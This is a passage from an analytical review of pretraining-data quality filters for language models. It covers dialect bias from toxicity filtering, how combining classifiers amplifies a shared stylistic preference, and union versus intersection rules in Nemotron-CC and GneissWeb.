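The best experiments on this question concern toxicity. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested models after applying methods to make their output less toxic. Perplexity rose much more on African American English and on text mentioning minority identities than on White-aligned English. The models also became worse at continuing text in African American English. This is probably because toxicity datasets link the dialect and identity terms with toxic language. However,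 detoxification methods work differently from a chain of quality filters.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) comes closer, because the researchers trained models on versions of C4 with toxic text removed. As they made the filter stricter, loss on the most toxic test documents rose from 3.16 to 3.52. They also checked how well the models predicted text about different groups and in different dialects. A survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), summarises both 2021 studies as finding that detoxifying training data marginalises dialects and mentions of minorities.

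*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a different kind of harm, which is that filtering out toxic text made a model worse at recognising toxic language, though also less likely to produce it. Quality filtering made the model both worse at recognising toxic language and more likely to produce it. A model that can't recognise abuse is less useful to the people who receive it, so a filter intended to protect a group could leave that group worse off.

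None of these experiments trained models with and without a full chain of quality filters and then compared how well the models worked for different groups. The audits show that filters change whose writing is in the data, but the effect on a current model's users is still an inference.

### Spam and separate thresholds

The main defence of the filters is that many of the excluded pages are spam or duplicates. Unequal pass rates don't prove that a filter is biased. If 20% of one group's pages are spam and 40% of another's are, a perfect spam filter keeps 80% of the first group's pages and 60% of the second's. A fairer test would be to have people label good pages from each group, then compare the pass rates of only those pages.

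Some evidence supports this defence. Deas and colleagues had readers judge texts with features of African American Language from the filtered version of C4. The readers thought about half were unlikely to be by native speakers, and that most of those weren't written by a human at all. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help by removing bad text, even though the text they keep doesn't closely resemble their examples of good text. However, the same study found that one classifier used length as a proxy for quality, because its good examples happened to be shorter than ordinary web pages. A rule like that could exclude a group for reasons unrelated to spam.

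The defence looks weaker for toxicity filters. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from their 2026 audit, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

Lucy and colleagues also note that exclusion isn't always a loss to the writer, because some people don't want developers to train models on their work.

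When filters exclude more of one group's writing without justification, a developer can set a separate threshold for each group. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the top 10% of pages within each language, so a language whose pages score lower overall doesn't lose a larger share of them. *Olmo 3* similarly ranks pages within topics, so jewellery shops' pages aren't compared with law firms' pages.

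Using a separate cutoff for each group may lower the quality of the data, depending on why the groups' scores differ. Suppose one group wrote 10% of a pool, and its scores follow the same bell curve as everyone else's but are half a standard deviation lower. A single cutoff that keeps the top 10% of the pool keeps 4% of this group's pages and 10.7% of the rest. Separate cutoffs that keep 10% of each replace about 6% of the kept set with lower-scoring pages. If the lower scores reflect worse pages, the developer has traded some quality for balance. If the classifier gives this group lower scores only because of its dialect, the change doesn't reduce quality and may improve the data.

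Separate thresholds also require reliable group labels. Language and topic are fairly easy to detect, but a dialect quota based on the model that Dodge and colleagues used would admit many lists of rappers' names mislabelled as dialect. Gururangan and colleagues warn that recording authors' demographics on a large scale would be a form of surveillance.

With hard vetoes, it may be simpler to change the rule with the largest gap. Dodge and colleagues recommend not using word lists. Dropping them would bring back medical and legal pages, but Deas and colleagues found that C4's list also removed many texts that their three readers considered inappropriate or stereotyped. For pages that mix languages, a developer could run the English filter on each paragraph and keep the English ones instead of discarding the whole page.

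## Why do several quality filters favour the same style of writing?

Developers who combine quality filters usually hope that each will make up for the others' mistakes, and this works for mistakes that only one filter makes. But if every filter gives higher scores to the same style of writing, combining them gives that style a larger share of the kept set, even if the developers never meant to select for it.

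### The examples behind the scores

Most quality filters compare a page, directly or indirectly, with something their developers chose as a standard of good text.

| Filter | Standard of good text |
|---|---|
| CCNet | Wikipedia |
| GPT-3's classifier | Books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit |
| PaLM's classifier | Wikipedia and books |
| DCLM's classifier | Responses to instructions, and explanations from Reddit |
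| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | A judge model's view of what is useful for teaching |

CCNet, a 2020 pipeline for Common Crawl, used the Wikipedia-based filter described in the first section. Deas and colleagues tested a filter of the same type.

DCLM's instruction data comes from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million requests and responses, many of them written by GPT-4.

FineWeb-Edu uses a description of the desired text, written into the prompt for its judge model, in place of a reference text. A page earns its third point for being coherent and introducing ideas from the school curriculum. The fourth point requires a "clear and consistent writing style", like that of a textbook chapter, and the fifth requires writing that is easy to follow. The prompt also includes an instruction to withhold the top marks from material too advanced for schoolchildren. The score therefore depends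 on a page's presentation and difficulty as well as on what it teaches.

Encyclopedia articles, chatbot answers, Reddit explanations and textbook chapters differ in tone, but they all explain a subject to a reader who doesn't know it, mostly in complete sentences and without straying from the topic. Reviews, stories, song lyrics and forum arguments are usually quite different.

### How combining filters strengthens a shared preference

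A simple model shows what happens when filters have a preference in common. Let f be how strongly a page shows the shared style, and let eᵢ be everything peculiar to filter i, including its errors. If f and all the eᵢ are independent and have a variance of 1, we can write each filter's score as

sᵢ = √r × f + √(1 − r) × eᵢ

Any two scores then have a correlation of r, and each score has a correlation of √r with the shared style. When a developer averages k scores, the part that comes from f stays the same size. The peculiar parts partly cancel, and their combined variance falls from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between the average and f is therefore

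√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

The fraction under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. Ostendorff (2026) uses it in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* to calculate how well a few pages represent a whole website.

The table uses r = 0.2, a weak correlation. The last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that the pipeline keeps the top 10% of pages.

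| Filters averaged | Correlation with the shared style | Share of variance from the shared style | Kept pages' average on the shared style, in standard deviations above the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 33% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 56% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 71% | 1.48 |

Hard vetoes have a similar effect. If five equally strict vetoes together keep 10% of the pool, each would keep about 54% on its own, and the pages that pass all five would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the pool's mean on the shared style. This shift is smaller than with averaging but well above the 0.78 from one filter that keeps 10%.

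The formula doesn't show whether the shared preference is harmful. If it is a preference for accuracy or good sense, strengthening it is the reason for using several filters. In practice the filters probably share a preference for both quality and style. Suppose 10% of the variance in each score comes from real quality, 10% from style and 80% from independent errors. In the average of five such scores, quality accounts for 28% of the variance, style for 28% and errors for 44%. The average is a much better measure of quality than any single score, but it also selects more strongly for style. Adding more filters of the same kind doesn't improve the ratio of quality to style.

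Real filters are more complicated than this, since some pairs have more in common than others and the filters may share several preferences. Experiments are needed to show whether style is one of them.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

The most direct test changes a page's style while trying to keep its content the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each document with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two educational classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project.

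| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts pages whose original version scored 2 or lower. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for the Mixtral version. The 6% is probably right, because it appears in the detailed comparison of all three classifiers. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest average rise, but it still let in about 1% of the rewritten pages at a stricter threshold of 4. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rate it the worst of the three at keeping rewritten pages out at that threshold.

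In one example, rewriting a tea review raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76. The new version had a heading and called the writer "the user", but it contained no more information about tea. A lesson plan on binary code already read like teaching material, and rewriting it barely changed its score, from 4.17 to 4.15.

The researchers also sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26, so the effect isn't limited to subjects that Wikipedia covers well.

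The experiment shows that the same facts can pass or fail depending on how they are written, but it has two weaknesses. Rewriting may also have made some pages clearer and more coherent, which the FineWeb-Edu prompt explicitly rewards, so part of the rise may be deserved. The experiment also didn't compare Wikipedia's style with any other, so the classifiers might give a similar boost to any text that a language model has tidied up.

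All three classifiers are also built on the same small embedding model. Some of their similarity may come from that model, and some from the judge models that graded their training examples.

To check whether the judge contributed to this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students per document. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than those of the judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This suggests that the judge scores documents too high and that the classifier learned some of this bias.

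However, the figure of 0.77 doesn't apply to ordinary web pages. The researchers started with the documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, then sampled them so that each of the judge's scores was equally common. Both steps probably widen the gap. High scores are rare on the web, so a sample with as many 5s as 1s has unusually many pages that the judge may have overrated. The students' lower marks also don't prove that the pages are worse training data, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that agreement with human judgments doesn't necessarily predict how efficiently a model learns from the selected text.

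### Why different references can lead to similar choices

As the last section mentioned, the pages a classifier keeps don't closely resemble its reference text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains why. A classifier learns to tell the reference from ordinary web pages, and an ideal one gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web measure how common such a page is in each collection. The ranking depends on the ratio between them. If one kind of page makes up 10% of both the reference and the web, it scores 0.5. If another kind makes up only 1% of the reference but 0.05% of the web, it scores 0.95. The classifier therefore favours whatever sets the reference apart from the web, even if it is unusual in the reference too.

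Classifiers with different reference texts may favour similar writing partly because their contrasting examples are nearly always ordinary web pages, full of advertising, menus and chat. Wikipedia and GPT-4's answers differ from each other, but both are orderly and explanatory, unlike those pages.

The study tested its account by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict data selections, using several reference texts. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with every reference except ARC-Easy, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself.

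To find out why, the researchers split one reference, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As selection became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top group but became much worse at predicting the bottom one. The selected data came to resemble only the part of KnowledgePile that was least like the web.

They also mapped the sets of documents kept by different classifiers, using the average meaning of each set. As selection became stricter, these sets generally moved closer to the questions in common benchmarks. This fits the idea of a shared preference, but a two-dimensional map of averages loses much detail, and in some of the study's other maps the top-scoring pages were not the closest to the benchmarks.

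Some quirks are specific to one filter. The preference for short pages described in the last section appeared when the reference was OpenOrca, a set of instructions and responses, but not when it was KnowledgePile. In the formula above, a preference like this belongs in eᵢ, and averaging the two classifiers would weaken it.

### Topics and formats after filtering

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured which kinds of page the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers keep. The study introduced WebOrganizer, which classifies pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. A format is close to a register, and examples include tutorials, comment sections and academic writing. The researchers labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens, then compared its make-up with that of the pages the classifiers selected.

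Both classifiers increased the share of text about politics, health, history, and science and technology. They also increased the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. These formats all explain things, as expected from the reference texts.

The classifiers also differed. FineWeb-Edu's changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM's kept far more pages about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing. A filter that favours good explanations on Reddit might well keep a guide to beating a video game that a filter for school materials would reject.

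Wettig and colleagues then asked how much of each filter's benefit came from changing the mix of topics and formats. They copied the proportions each filter produced, but picked pages at random within each combination of topic and format. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training data | Filter itself (%) | Same mix, random pages (%) | Share of the filter's gain |
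|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected corpus | 51.6 | | |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2 | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM's classifier | 55.1 | 52.8 | 35% |

Although both are called "quality" filters, most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit on these tasks came from choosing certain kinds of page, while most of DCLM's came from choosing between pages of the same kind.

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection was worse at predicting ordinary web pages than the one trained on the unselected corpus, with a perplexity of 14.7 on held-out web text compared with 12.1. Copying only the selection's mix of topics and formats raised perplexity to 12.9, less than a third of the full increase. The classifier must therefore also be selecting unusual text within each category, and style is one plausible reason. The categories are broad, though, so the difference could also come from narrower subjects within them.

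### Which registers help a model

Narrowing a corpus to the favoured style would do little harm if that style produced better models in every respect. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training separate models on individual registers. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens of English web text. The researchers chose a version of the corpus with few cleaning rules, so that earlier filters would not have removed much of any one register.

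Among models trained on a single register, the best on average across nine benchmarks were trained on descriptions of things or people, how-to instructions, or pages that both instruct and inform. This supports the filters' preference for explanation. But opinion, which includes reviews and opinion blogs, came fourth, and news was among the worst despite its polished writing.

Each register's performance varied by task. The how-to model was near the top on questions about physical objects but among the worst on MMLU's exam questions. Narrative text helped with questions about social situations, but the narrative model was barely better than guessing on hard science questions. The opinion model did well on questions about everyday knowledge and social situations.

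Mixing registers worked better than using any one alone. Myntti and colleagues started with the instructive and descriptive registers. Adding opinion improved results a lot, and the resulting model beat one trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative made little further difference, and then adding forum discussions and transcribed speech lowered the average. However, the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so each addition left less room for the other registers, and forum text may not be harmful in itself.

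The tea review belongs to the opinion register, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it 0.52 out of 5. One review proves little, but it shows how a filter built around teaching could remove text that helps a model in other ways. The benchmarks are also biased, because they consist largely of questions with a single correct answer. None measures whether a model can write a poem or follow an argument between friends. If developers judge filters only by such tests, they will tend to keep those that favour explanatory text.

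### Code in filtered web text

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that quality filtering makes data less diverse, and that the DCLM classifier systematically excludes pages about code. Its method ignores quality and picks documents whose embeddings differ most from those already selected.

Their results are less clear-cut. They had each method select 40% of about 30 million web documents, then counted the pages related to code.

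| Selection method | Code-related pages, compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' diversity method | +87% |
| DCLM classifier | +54% |
| NemoCurator classifier | +37% |
| QuRater | −17% |
| Dolma 3 classifier | −29% |

DCLM's classifier kept less code than the diversity method but much more than random selection. This makes sense because code makes up 18.2% of OpenHermes, the classifier's main source of good examples. Models trained only on the selected web pages ranked in the same order at predicting code, with 2.56 bits per byte for the diversity method, 2.67 for DCLM's classifier and 2.73 for random selection (lower is better). The claim that quality filters exclude code fits QuRater and the Dolma 3 classifier better, since both kept less code than random selection did.

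DCLM's selection was also slightly more diverse than a random one on the study's main measure, the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of document a set contains. DCLM's selection scored 179, compared with 168 for random selection and 204 for the diversity method.

This doesn't rule out a narrower style, because the Vendi score depends on embeddings, which may mainly reflect a page's topic. When Wettig and colleagues grouped pages by their embeddings, the groups matched topics much better than formats (0.46 against 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). They used a different embedding model, but the same could easily be true here. A set of clear explanations of a thousand subjects would then score as diverse despite their similar style.

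### How classifiers can disagree and still share a style

There is good evidence that classifiers often choose different pages. Su and colleagues, for example, found only a 10.1% overlap between the documents that two classifiers rated as high quality. If the classifiers shared a strong preference for one style, we might expect more overlap.

But the simple model above predicts very little overlap when the shared preference is weak. Suppose two filters have a correlation of 0.2 and each keeps its top 10%. Only 1.7% of the pool passes both, which is about 9% of the pages that pass at least one. If the filters were independent, that share would be 5%. Yet the pages each filter keeps average 0.78 standard deviations above the pool on the shared style. Two developers could compare their selections, find that more than 90% of the pages appear in only one of them, and not notice that both selections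 had shifted equally far towards encyclopedic prose.

Low overlap is therefore compatible with a shared style, though it isn't evidence for one. Correlations between the full sets of scores are more informative. Ostendorff calculated these for twelve classifiers on 462,494 documents from Common Crawl, and most of the general quality classifiers agreed to some extent. Nemotron-CC's three classifiers were positively correlated with one another, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier agreed most closely with the one for GneissWeb, a corpus from IBM.

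DCLM's classifier correlated weakly with most of the others and negatively (−0.46) with Nemotron-CC's general quality classifier, so pages that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. This seems hard to reconcile with all the filters sharing a preference.

Language may explain much of this correlation. About half the websites in the sample were not in English. DCLM's classifier learned from English examples and apparently gives unreliable scores to other languages. Its median score was 0.29 for non-English websites and 0.0005 for English ones. Nemotron-CC's quality classifier gave English websites higher scores, with about 90% of them above 0.40 and about 90% of non-English websites below it. As with the overlap between filters on Common Crawl, the mix of languages could account for the correlation by itself. Most pipelines filter by language first, so their developers need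 the correlations within English, which the study does not report.

The study also correlated each website's classifier scores with the share of its pages that passed the GneissWeb filter. The correlation was 0.53 to 0.54 for Nemotron-CC's classifiers, 0.29 for FineWeb-Edu's and −0.06 for DCLM's. All but DCLM's are higher than the 0.2 in the example, but these correlations don't show whether the classifiers agree about style, subject or real quality.

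### What happens when filters are stacked

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether adding quality filters keeps narrowing a corpus's style. The evidence that classifiers reward a style comes from scoring pages with one classifier at a time, and the argument about combining classifiers is inferred from the formula.

Some studies compare single filters with whole pipelines. The Beam report plots data quality against the amount of text left, both for individual scores at different thresholds and for complete sets of rules. Mohri and colleagues trained models on text from single heuristic filters and from the full DCLM pipeline. But neither comparison isolates style. A complete pipeline is also usually stricter than any one of its filters, so it would change the mix of registers more even if its filters shared no preference.

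A fair test would apply one filter to a pool of English text, then two, then three, adjusting the thresholds so that every kept set is the same size, and measure the share of each register in each set. If the formula is right, the share of explanatory text should rise with each added filter, but by less each time. Repeating the test with the filters in a different order would show whether one of them caused most of the change.

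Real pipelines combine filters that probably favour the same style of writing. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, describes a classifier that removes noisy text, an educational score modelled on FineWeb-Edu's, and a step that favours groups of pages about science, technical documentation and reasoning. The pipeline keeps the top 50% by educational score in one training phase and the top 35% in the next.

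One way to limit the effect while keeping quality filters is to rank pages within each topic, as *Olmo 3* does, and also within each format, with each group's share fixed in advance. When Wettig and colleagues did this, average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM's. They had tuned the shares on two of the nine benchmarks, which may explain some of the improvement. The filters may also still favour certain styles within each group.

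A developer can adapt the rewriting experiment to find out which filters react to style and whether they react in the same direction. This involves rewriting a few thousand pages in several styles, such as an encyclopedia entry, a chatty blog post and plain notes. If two filters' scores both rise for the encyclopedia version and fall for the blog post, averaging them won't remove the preference. Adding a filter that checks something else, such as factual accuracy, would help more than adding a third classifier of the same kind.

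## Should a document need one classifier's approval or every classifier's?

When quality classifiers disagree about a page, a developer needs a rule for whether to keep it. A union (the pass-any rule from the first section) keeps a page if at least one classifier approves it, while an intersection (pass-all) requires every classifier's approval. A union recovers good pages that some classifiers miss, but it also lets in bad pages that any one classifier wrongly approves. An intersection keeps out most of the bad pages but loses many good ones.

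### Error rates under each rule

Suppose a fifth of the pages in a pool are good and a developer has three classifiers. Each approves 60% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good pages rejected | Bad pages accepted | Share of pool kept | Bad pages in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 40% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Any of the three approves (union) | 6% | 27% | 40% | 54% |
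| At least two approve | 35% | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| All three approve (intersection) | 78% | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |

The union loses a good page only if all three classifiers reject it, which happens to 6% of good pages (0.4³). But bad pages outnumber good ones four to one in this pool, so they make up more than half of what the union keeps. The majority rule loses fewer good pages and keeps fewer bad ones than a single classifier does, because two classifiers have to make the same mistake about a page.

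A page approved by exactly one of the three classifiers has a 23% chance of being good, barely higher than that of a page picked at random, because the two rejections nearly cancel the approval. If two classifiers approve the page, the chance is 80%.

These differences shrink when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If all three always made the same errors, every row would match the first. Real classifiers share some errors because they give high scores to the same style of writing.

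Developers rarely know the classifiers' error rates, because measuring them takes a large sample of human-labelled pages. *FUSE* (2026) describes a way to estimate error rates without labels and use the estimates to choose how to combine the verdicts. The method applies to verifiers, which check whether a model's answers are right. It would be harder to use on web pages, because a "good" page is less clearly defined than a right answer.

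### Rules that keep the same amount of text

The rules in the table keep very different amounts of text. A developer who needs a fixed number of tokens would therefore set stricter thresholds for a union than for an intersection. The union would then keep pages that score very high on at least one classifier, while the intersection would keep pages that score acceptably on all of them.

The next table compares the rules for two independent scores that follow bell curves, assuming a page's value is their sum. It shows how far the kept pages' average value is above the pool's average, in standard deviations of one score.

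| Share of pool kept | Union | Intersection | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The intersection does better when the developer keeps a small share of the pool, and the union does better when they keep most of it. A strict union keeps any page with a very high score on one measure, however low its score on the other. A lenient union sensibly discards only the pages that score poorly on both. The sum beats both methods whatever share the developer keeps, as in the animal-breeding comparison.

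The ranking changes if a page's value isn't a sum. One classifier might recognise good textbooks, and another might recognise good forum explanations. A page needs to be only one of these, so it makes sense to keep the union, meaning every page that at least one classifier approves. If each classifier detects a different serious defect, the developer should require approval from every classifier.

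### How Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers

Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC for training runs of around 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of their data, and roughly 80% of what remains in each consists of near-duplicates, so a run that long would repeat the same text many times. A union was a way to find more good text. The scoring has three steps:

1. Three classifiers score every document. Two predict educational value and learned from the same 460,000 pages as FineWeb-Edu's classifier, one with grades from a Mixtral model and the other with grades from Nemotron-4 340B. The third is DCLM's classifier. The team left out FineWeb-Edu's own classifier for licensing reasons, because a Llama 3 model had graded its examples.
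2. Each document gets the highest of its three bucket numbers, from 0 to 19, as the first section described.
3. The researchers group the 20 buckets into five quality labels, according to how text from each bucket affects a model.

For the last step, they took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 34% came from the bucket under test and the rest from the usual mix. Bucket 19 clearly produced the best model, though all the results from buckets 12 to 19 fell within about a point of one another. Buckets 12 to 18 differed only slightly, so a document's exact position below the top bucket indicated little about its value for training.

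The table shows how much text received each label. The last column is the calculated share of documents that would receive each label if the three rankings were unrelated.

| Label | Buckets | Share of tokens | Share of documents if the rankings were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% | 51.3% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% | 17.3% |
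| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% | 4.3% |

Taking the maximum moves documents into higher buckets. A document gets at least the medium label if at least one classifier ranks it in the top 40%, and 70% of the tokens got that label or a better one. The real distribution is surprisingly close to the one for unrelated rankings, even though two of the classifiers were trained on the same pages for the same purpose. If those two had picked the same top 5%, the top bucket could have held at most 10% of the documents. But the columns use different units, so unusually long documents in the top bucket could explain part of the similarity.

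### What the union gained

Su and colleagues measured the 10.1% overlap mentioned in the last section by running the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one crawl snapshot from 2021. They found 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality.

| Rated high quality by | Share of these documents |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 54.4% |

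The union is therefore 2.2 times the size of FineWeb-Edu's selection and about 1.5 times the size of DCLM's. The classifiers also favoured different websites. Only 368 sites were among the top 1,000 sources of approved pages for both. Britannica and NASA ranked high for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, while LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a fan fiction archive ranked high for DCLM's.

The researchers conclude that a union would find more of the good text. Low overlap alone doesn't show this, since two classifiers that approved pages at random would also disagree most of the time. One site that appears only on FineWeb-Edu's list has a name advertising wholesale Adidas shoes, and a union would keep its approved pages whatever they contain.

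Training models is a better test. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The crawl supplied 73% of the tokens, and only the crawl text differed between models.

| Classifier | Data rated high quality | MMLU (%) | Average of nine other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Mixtral grades | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron grades | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
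| Ensemble of the last three | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The ensemble selected about two to three times as much text as any single classifier and had the highest scores, but its lead in the last column depends on one test, Social IQA, which asks three-option questions about social situations. The models trained on DCLM's selection and on the Nemotron-graded selection each got about 34% right, about what guessing would achieve, while the other three got about 46%. Without that test, DCLM's selection has the highest average, 61.5%, and the ensemble averages 61.1%.

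Some of the ensemble's advantage may also come from having more text, and so repeating it less, rather than from having better text. Elsewhere in the study, the same 13 snapshots yielded between 1 and 1.8 trillion tokens, depending on how the team extracted and filtered the text. If these selections came from a pool of that size, training made at least five passes over the crawl text in FineWeb-Edu's 8% and two or three over the ensemble's 25%.

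This hardly matters to a developer who needs a lot of text, because the union supplied more than twice as much as DCLM's classifier without a clear loss of quality. But Su and colleagues had the resources to try only one way of combining the classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an average, a majority vote or an intersection with looser thresholds would have done better. Results for the finished corpus don't show this either. Its high-quality subset beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU, but nearly half of that subset is text that a language model wrote from the selected pages.

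### Letting good text skip the vetoes

The same study tested whether a classifier's approval should override heuristic filters. The filters came mainly from C4 and MassiveText, plus a check for similarity to Wikipedia and books. They removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 3 or higher. The published counts imply that they also removed about 24% of lower-scoring tokens, which is only slightly more.

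Su and colleagues then trained models on three versions of the corpus.

| Heuristic filters applied to | MMLU (%) | Average of eight other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No text | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only text not rated high quality | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the high-quality text from heuristic filtering raised MMLU scores by 2 points over filtering nothing and by 3.4 points over filtering everything. This is what we would expect if the heuristics help on poor text and hurt on good text. But filtering everything gave the best average on the other eight tasks, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

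The size of the MMLU gain is also hard to explain. The exemption brought back 23 billion tokens, less than 2% of a corpus of about 1.4 trillion. A change that small seems unlikely to add 3.4 points unless the training mix gave high-quality text extra weight, and the study gives no standard deviations. The 22% increase in the supply of high-quality tokens is a stronger argument for the exemption.

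The exemption is a union, like the one for code in Beam's pipeline. It suits rules that are proxies for quality, such as limits on repetition or punctuation, but not vetoes for serious defects.

### GneissWeb's mixed rule

Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, describe a corpus from IBM that uses "or" in some places and "and" in others. They started with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and wanted to keep about 10 trillion. After removing repeated passages, they gave each document four main scores:

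- **DCLM's classifier.**
- **A second classifier of their own.** Its good examples were mostly synthetic textbooks, stories and how-to articles, with some web pages that a judge model had rated highly for educational value.
- **Readability.** The formula adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. A higher score means harder reading.
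- **Token density.** This is the number of tokens divided by the number of characters. Very high or low values often indicate strings of codes or other abnormal text.

Write D and C for approval by the two classifiers, R for passing the readability test and T for passing the token density test. As published, the rule keeps a document if

[(D or C) and R] or [(D or C) and T]

Both halves contain the same first condition, so the rule simplifies to

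(D or C) and (R or T)

A document therefore needs at least one approval from each pair. Neither the readability test nor the token density test is a hard veto, because a document that fails one can still be accepted if it passes the other.

The thresholds for R and T also depend on subject. Pages on science, education, technology and health tend to have longer sentences, so a single readability limit would remove many good pages. The pipeline uses classifiers to recognise these four subjects and applies looser limits to them. Benchmark scores fell when the researchers extended the looser limits to news and politics, business and personal finance.

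The paper's examples show why the "or" between R and T is useful. One long list of synonyms with almost no full stops has a readability score of 510, and removing it seems right. But the token density filter also rejects passages of Plutarch in Greek with English translations and a site of traditional Inuit stories as low quality. Non-Latin scripts use many tokens per character, so a filter meant to catch gibberish also catches these pages. Under the combined rule, such a page can still be kept if it is readable and one classifier approves it.

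The examples of disagreement between the classifiers are less convincing. A page on the signs of Alzheimer's disease scored 0.00002 with DCLM's classifier and 0.86 with the IBM one, so requiring only one classifier's approval plausibly keeps a useful page. A page on why builders should hire a construction surveyor scored 0.0004 and 0.73. Emami Gohari and colleagues count it as a good page that DCLM's classifier missed, but it reads like generic marketing copy, and some curators would say DCLM's classifier was right to reject it.

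### Five rules on the same scores

Unlike Nemotron-CC's developers, the IBM team compared several rules on the same scores. They adjusted the classifier thresholds so that each rule kept at least 10 trillion tokens. For each rule, they trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models, each on a different random sample of 35 billion tokens, then averaged the results on 11 tasks. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three models.

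| Rule | In words | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | FineWeb as it is | 50.74 ± 0.39 |
| (D or C) or (R and T) | One classifier can outvote both other tests | 51.06 ± 0.11 |
| (D or C) and R and T | Three hard vetoes | 51.18 ± 0.53 |
| Two of (D or C), R, T | Majority vote | 51.19 ± 0.17 |
| (D and C) and (R or T) | Both classifiers must approve | 51.29 ± 0.05 |
| (D or C) and (R or T) | The rule used for GneissWeb | 51.66 ± 0.19 |

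The last two rows directly compare union and intersection, since only the "or" between the classifiers changes. The union led by 0.37 points, about twice the larger standard deviation. This is suggestive but not conclusive with three models per rule, especially since the researchers were picking the best of five. The chosen rule kept about 51% of documents, so the simple calculation above would predict a small difference between union and intersection.

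The other four rules scored within a quarter of a point of one another, which is too close to rank them. Every rule beat no filtering by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The researchers repeated part of the comparison with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The chosen rule scored 63.09 ± 0.10, the three hard vetoes 62.65 ± 0.37 and no filter 61.05 ± 0.25. Both rules use "D or C", so the result supports softening the readability and token density tests but does not show whether to require one classifier's approval or both. The researchers chose the three vetoes as the runner-up from the experiments with smaller models, although requiring both classifiers had scored slightly higher there.

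A third-party summary of the 2026 conference version of *GneissWeb* lists further results on a subset of eight tasks. Each classifier alone scored 52.3% to 52.5%, and their union scored 52.9%. The chosen rule scored 54.3%, and the other combinations scored 52.6% to 53.5%. These gaps are wider than in the 2025 version, but the summary gives no standard deviations.

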